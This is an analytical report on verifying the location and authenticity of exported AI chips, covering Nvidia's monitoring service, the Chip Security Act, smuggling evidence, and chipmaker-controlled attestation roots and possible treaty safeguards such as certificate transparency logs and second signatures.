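Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It doesn't give a total for comparison, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had sold about 8.5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. The service covers very roughly 1% of that number, and a smaller share if later sales are included.

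Voltgrid News lists what Nvidia hasn't disclosed:

- when the neoclouds have to comply
- which GPU generations the requirement covers
- what happens to a company that declines
- whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, will see the data outside audits

The choice of GPU generations makes a big difference to the value of the data, because the service can't attest Hopper GPUs.

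### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia decides which customers its rule covers and how long the rule lasts. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would put a similar duty into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, directly quotes the main clauses of the committee's version of the bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and location pings. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and one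 would be enough to meet the requirement.

The Act could therefore take full effect without anyone using a device key. If Commerce chose inspections, officials could keep reading serial numbers. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to happen at short notice, which would give an owner time to move chips between sites.

The committee's version sets these deadlines:

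| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism for exported chips | One year after the Act becomes law |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks | One year after the Act becomes law |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Two years after the Act becomes law |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after the assessment |

The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first two steps. If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a mechanism until December 2027, or any stronger one until the end of 2030, although Commerce can act sooner.

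The bill now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in Bloomberg that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott approved its inclusion on 3 December 2026, after House and Senate leaders had done the same. Her sources expected the negotiators' text within days and said that the bill had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The deadlines above could change in the final text.

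### Is the smuggling large enough to justify it?

The sponsors argue that smuggled American chips help China's military and its AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays their main example, a committee report's conclusion that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The non-profit C4ADS (2026) traces other routes into China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

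Infobae reports that Nvidia, in an October 2026 statement, said the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Evidence on the total amount diverted is poor. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving through regional trade routes, while prosecutors allege that the Super Micro scheme alone diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers. If the prosecutors are even roughly right, a chance to catch the next such scheme is worth spending a few million dollars a year on landmarks.

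### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Supporters answer that chips already have the necessary hardware. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, says that adding the feature wouldn't take Nvidia much work. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions.

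Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia's representatives never put the statement in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked about it. His account is still credible, because less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its own location tool. That announcement also makes it hard to call location checks infeasible. It is fairer to call them untested, since nobody has shown that timing works on a large fleet whose owners are trying to defeat it. Nvidia could also build a location check without being able to stop smugglers from evading it.

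### Would it make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a flaw in the mechanism could expose the locations of chips in American military and infrastructure systems, because manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States. It also fears a kill switch, because the Senate's 2025 version directed officials to study ways of modifying the function of smuggled chips. It cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the National Security Agency designed in 1993. A year later, an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in that access.

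CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence. A manufacturer could still add one, but the clause does answer the fear that the Act would force Nvidia to do so.

The comparison with Clipper is weak for a timing check, because signing a nonce doesn't give the landmark access to the chip's data. The concern about location data is more serious. Any intelligence service would be interested in a database of where every advanced GPU is, and a monitoring agent that talks to an outside server gives attackers one more program to target. Operators of sensitive sites could avoid both risks if Commerce accepted on-site inspections instead, which the CAIS Action Fund recommends for data centres with no outside connection.

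### Does a location say enough?

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or a cluster controlled by a Chinese intermediary, and that its location doesn't show which. He is right, but the Act is aimed at chips that cross a border. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rules on remote access deal with who is using the chips.

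Hoefer also expects honest companies to bear the costs while smugglers evade the checks. Transformer points out that foreign buyers might switch to Huawei to avoid American surveillance. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. IAPS argues instead that reliable location checks could help trade by reducing the need to restrict exports to whole countries. Both effects are plausible. Malaysian buyers who now need a licence for each shipment might well prefer a daily location check, if the US government offered them that choice.

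### When a chip doesn't answer

All of this assumes that the chip answers. The landmark can see three things, and only the first is informative:

| What the landmark receives | What follows |
|---|---|
| A fast signed answer | The chip, or a copy of its key, is nearby |
| A slow signed answer | The chip works but could be in any of several countries |
| No answer | The chip could be anywhere, in any condition |

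A diverted GPU will normally be in the last row, because its new owner can remove the agent, block the landmarks or disconnect the cluster from the internet. IAPS compares location checks with the registers that mobile networks use to reject stolen phones. But location checks are easier to avoid, because a GPU can keep working without contacting a landmark, whereas a phone needs the network.

Legitimately owned GPUs also lose contact with the regulator, because of repairs or network faults. Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 GPUs. Smugglers have taken 100 of them, all now out of contact, and on a typical day 1% of the rest are offline. About 1,100 GPUs would be out of contact, and only 9% of those would be smuggled. If owners had two weeks to restore contact, and all but 50 of the legitimately owned GPUs came back, 150 would remain out of contact, two-thirds of them smuggled. A missed deadline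 is therefore a useful lead, but only if legitimate owners have a reason to meet the deadline.

The licensed buyer or the exporter must therefore have a duty to answer, because a buyer in Shenzhen who ends up with the chip is already breaking the rules and American officials can't reach him. But the licensed buyer may also be out of reach, since smugglers often use shell companies that disappear after the sale, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer. For small or new buyers, the regulator could ask for a deposit before export or make the seller share the liability.

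The committee's version of the Chip Security Act contains part of such a duty. Commerce would have to require companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. Companies would therefore have to report a chip that keeps failing to respond. This clause may matter more to enforcement than the choice of mechanism. But a report only starts an investigation, and Commerce would decide how long a reasonable time is.

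Avellar and Grunewald describe a follow-up check in which officials would name a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it by courier to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The owner would struggle to meet that deadline if the chip were in another country. Removing a GPU is routine, because data centres already replace broken ones. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 GPUs should expect to replace four or five a year, so one that claimed 200 unresponsive GPUs were broken would have to produce the broken chips.

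Foster also plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae. A diverted chip that didn't respond to checks would then lose some or all of its usefulness, so its holder would have a reason to let it respond. The law would also make the kill-switch objection much stronger, because a fault in the licensing system could stop legitimate data centres from working. It would presumably affect only chips built or updated to require a licence, so the millions of GPUs already abroad could keep running without one.

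## Who controls the root of the chain

A chip's answer is only as trustworthy as the signature on the chip's certificate, even if the owner lets the chip answer every request. For the Intel, AMD and Nvidia identities, that signature traces back to the chipmaker. The fifth premise behind reusing the existing certificate chains is that regulators and owners can both rely on whoever holds the root key.

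### Five powers

A chipmaker that holds the root also usually runs the services that verifiers depend on. Together these give it five powers:

| Power | What the chipmaker could do with it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a device | Vouch for a chip that doesn't exist | Someone with a separate count of chips could notice the surplus |
| Decline to certify | Refuse a certificate for a CPU's new key after a security update | The old certificate works until it expires, and an H100 certifies its own new keys |
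| Withdraw a certificate | Make a genuine chip fail | Only verifiers that do a revocation check notice |
| Publish or withhold reference values | Approve harmful firmware, or make harmless firmware fail | A verifier can still check the chip's identity |
| End a service | Cut everyone off from new certificates, revocation answers or reference values | Saved copies work until they expire |

The last two powers matter even for a chip whose own certificate practically never expires. In Intel's sample result for two B200s, the certificates that authenticate the reference values for the GPUs' driver and start-up firmware expire in late 2027. If Nvidia stopped renewing them, the GPUs could still prove their identity, but a strict verifier would reject their firmware.

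Intel's customers depend on similar renewals. Jun Kimura, of the company Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would replace the certificate for signing its TCB tables before it expired on 21 May 2025. A moderator replied that Intel had issued a new one that day. A treaty body would want a firmer commitment than a forum reply. Intel supplies its certificates, revocation lists and TCB tables under its own terms of use.

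### How Intel retired EPID

Intel has already ended one attestation service. Customers using its earlier attestation method for SGX sent signed evidence to a web service, where Intel verified it. The method used *Enhanced Privacy ID* (EPID), which is related to the TPM's anonymous attestation. Each processor had a signing key that belonged to a group, and a signature identified the group but not the individual processor.

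In its *End of Life Announcement*, Intel told active users of its EPID service to move to another method before the service closed. They could use DCAP, which lets customers build their own verification service, or Intel Trust Authority, another service that Intel runs. Intel limited access to the test version of the EPID service from 29 September 2024 and shut down every version on 2 April 2025. Intel explained that many products that used EPID were past the end of their servicing lifetime, and that newer products support only DCAP.

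Secret Network and Oasis, two blockchains that use SGX, both had to switch to DCAP, Intel's newer attestation system. Secret Network scheduled its switch for 21 May 2024, almost a year before the deadline, citing Intel's plans. Oasis adopted DCAP and, months later, closed the server that had relayed its requests to Intel.

After the shutdown, a processor could still sign EPID evidence, but Intel no longer verified it. Intel now lists DCAP's method as the only form of remote attestation SGX supports. A processor that can't use that method can still run enclaves but can't prove to an outsider that it is doing so.

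Intel handled EPID's retirement fairly considerately, giving notice and offering a replacement that depends less on Intel. A chip registry would have lost little, because EPID hid which processor was responding. The problem for a regulator is that Intel alone chose the date, partly to stop supporting old products. A treaty might require recognising a chip for longer than its maker wants to support it.

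Intel has also planned to retire two old versions of the interface to DCAP's certification service. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3* that the retirement would be delayed from 30 April to 13 May 2026. Retiring these versions is a much smaller change, since customers can move to a newer version of the same service.

### The chipmaker as certifier and seller

There are good reasons to leave the root with the chipmaker. The best time to match a key to a chip is in the factory, before anyone else has had access to it. An authority that first sees the chip later has to rely on the chipmaker's signature, as data-centre operators do when they issue their own certificates. The chipmaker also already has the factory equipment and revocation services, which a new authority would take years to replace.

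Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips, so the claim that only the chipmaker sees them being made is slightly overstated. Those companies could give a regulator a separate count.

The main argument against vendor control is that the chipmaker has a commercial interest in the result. Suppose a customer that buys $1 billion of GPUs a year can't account for 200 of them, worth $8 million at an assumed $40,000 each. Nvidia could report the loss and revoke the missing GPUs' certificates, or accept the customer's explanation that they broke. It could be prosecuted for not reporting the loss, but reporting it could put next year's order at risk.

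A chipmaker also has to obey its home government. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. Ordering Nvidia to misuse its root key would be much more drastic, and a court might block the order, but a Chinese owner couldn't rule out the possibility. American officials could have Nvidia revoke the certificates of declared Chinese GPUs to make China appear to be breaking a treaty. They could also have Nvidia certify spare keys, which would let an American data centre operator pretend to still have GPUs it had moved to a secret site.

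The US government isn't a neutral supervisor either, because it earns money from chip sales it oversees. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that the government collects a 25% tariff on the value of H200s sold to China, while its Commerce Department reviews the Chinese companies involved.

Outsiders also have few ways to check what the chipmaker has certified. The menu on *NDIS PKI*, Nvidia's site for device certificates, lists root and intermediate certificates, revocation queries and a page for reporting a compromised key, but no audit report or record of the certificates Nvidia has issued. The main browsers, by contrast, accept website certificate authorities only if they pass regular outside audits.

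### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025, China publicly questioned whether its companies could trust Nvidia's chips. About two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to a meeting on 31 July over "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

The CAC claimed that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. It also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, mentioned Senator Tom Cotton's bill to require location checks. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

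In August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, alleged that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut down Nvidia chips remotely, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked Nvidia for "convincing security proofs".

Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. It distinguished such a switch from optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent, like a phone's "find my phone" feature.

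Neither the CAC nor Nvidia published evidence that outsiders could test. The CAC's statement didn't name any experts or describe any experiments, and Nvidia's post didn't include test results or an outside review of the H20. Nvidia may have given the CAC more information in private.

The CAC was partly right about the technology. Less than five months later, Nvidia announced monitoring software that could estimate a GPU's location. But this doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden location function, and it is even weaker evidence for the claim about remote shutdown. Nvidia's comparison with optional software has become less convincing, because Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring tool. The neoclouds know about the software, but they could lose their supply of GPUs if they refuse it.

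Device certificates couldn't have settled the dispute. A successful attestation would have shown that an H20 was running genuine Nvidia firmware, but China was worried about what genuine Nvidia firmware and silicon might do. To check for hidden functions, independent engineers would have had to examine the firmware's source code and take sample chips apart, and they still might have missed a well-hidden one.

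The summons wasn't a penalty, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) puts Nvidia's likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Losing sales was a much bigger threat. By 12 August, Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

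In January 2026, China restricted imports of the H200 too. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security concerns, support for domestic chipmakers and bargaining with Washington as possible motives. China may have raised the H20 allegations for any of these reasons, so the allegations are weak evidence of a backdoor, though better evidence that a treaty with China couldn't rely on Nvidia's assurances.

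### Verification offline

An inspector with saved copies of the chipmaker's data, such as those in Intel's cache, can verify evidence even if the chipmaker refuses to serve one country on the day of the visit. This wasn't possible with EPID, because Intel had to verify each new piece of evidence itself.

Nvidia's revocation service answers queries about individual certificates, so an inspector who queried only the GPUs to be checked would reveal to Nvidia which ones they were. To keep the selection secret, the inspector would have to collect an answer for every registered GPU before the visit.

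Saved data also expires. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security company, describes a critical fix to software that checks Intel attestations on a blockchain. The software had not correctly tested whether Intel's data was within its validity dates. If a chipmaker closed its service, a regulator could decide to accept expired data. The signatures would still identify the chips, but the regulator wouldn't learn about keys stolen after it saved the data. It would also still trust every certificate the chipmaker had signed before then.

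### Public logs of certificates

Website certificates offer a model for monitoring what the chipmaker signs. Under *certificate transparency*, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and the main browsers reject certificates without one. A bank, for example, can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

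The log's operator can't quietly change an old entry, because it publishes a single hash that depends on all of them. Take four certificates with the toy hashes 4, 9, 2 and 7. To combine two hashes, multiply the first by 10, add the second, and take the remainder after dividing by 19:

1. The first pair gives 10 × 4 + 9 = 49, which leaves 11.
2. The second pair gives 10 × 2 + 7 = 27, which leaves 8.
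3. The two results give 10 × 11 + 8 = 118, which leaves 4. The log publishes this 4.

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only the 7 and the 11, and the checker repeats steps 2 and 3. If someone later changed the third hash from 2 to 3, the final result would be 14 instead of 4. For a log of 10 million certificates, such a proof needs only 24 hashes.

A log like this would stop a chipmaker from certifying keys in secret, as long as verifiers rejected any chip that wasn't in it. Inspectors would also have to check that they had all received the same published hash, so that the operator couldn't show them different logs. The log would give regulators a complete list of certified chips, which they currently lack. If the log also included reference values, China could check whether Nvidia had approved firmware that nobody else received.

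But the log wouldn't show that each key belongs to a real chip. On the web, a bank can spot a false certificate for its site because it knows which ones it requested. A nonexistent GPU has no owner to make that check, so somebody would have to compare the log with the manufacturers' production records. The chipmaker could keep its sales figures private by letting only inspectors read the log.

### Audited signing ceremonies

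Outside witnesses at a chipmaker's signing ceremony could make sure that the root key stays inside a hardware security module and that nobody there certifies an extra signing authority. This would protect against a corrupt employee, and against a government that wanted a secret copy of a new root key.

It wouldn't cover the certificates for individual chips, which factories sign every working day. Auditors could require each factory's security module to keep a count of its signatures. If a factory shipped 10,000 chips and scrapped 300 after certifying them, the count should be 10,300. The auditors would then have to trust the module's counter and the record of scrapped chips.

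A new ceremony also can't show whether someone copied an older root key. Replacing that root wouldn't help with millions of existing GPUs unless inspectors could examine them again.

### A second signature

A regulator or international body could certify each chip's key in addition to the chipmaker, and treaty inspectors could reject any chip without both signatures. The chipmaker alone couldn't then get a fake accepted. If the chipmaker closed a service or revoked a certificate for political reasons, the second signature would remain valid, and the treaty could specify when inspectors may rely on that signature alone.

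The regulator can publish a signed list of public keys instead of storing the second signature in the chip. This is useful because some Nvidia components accept only Nvidia's attestation certificates.

Secret Network already does something similar on a small scale by requiring each machine to have a valid Intel attestation and be on the network's list of approved machines. Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades* described a plan to let the network's members add machines by vote. Machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud would be exempt, so the network relies on Microsoft for those. Secret Network (2026) plans a similar exemption for machines with Intel's ownership endorsements.

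A second signature is useful only if the signer independently checks what it signs. An official who signs whatever list Nvidia sends will also sign any fakes on it. The signer should have staff in the factory, or at least compare the list with independent production records. The Commerce Department's review of H200 buyers is not encouraging, because the department approved New Matrix, a company whose listed address turned out to be an empty space in an industrial park.

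A treaty would also have to settle who signs. If *n* parties hold signing keys and a chip needs signatures from *k* of them, then *k* dishonest parties can certify a fake, while *n* − *k* + 1 can block a genuine chip. If the United States and China both have to sign, neither can certify a fake alone, but either can refuse to certify the other's new chips. With five signers and a threshold of three, it takes three signers to certify a fake or to block a genuine chip, though the United States and China would have to agree on the other three signers. They could agree that chips already certified stay valid during a dispute, so a refusal would affect only new ones.
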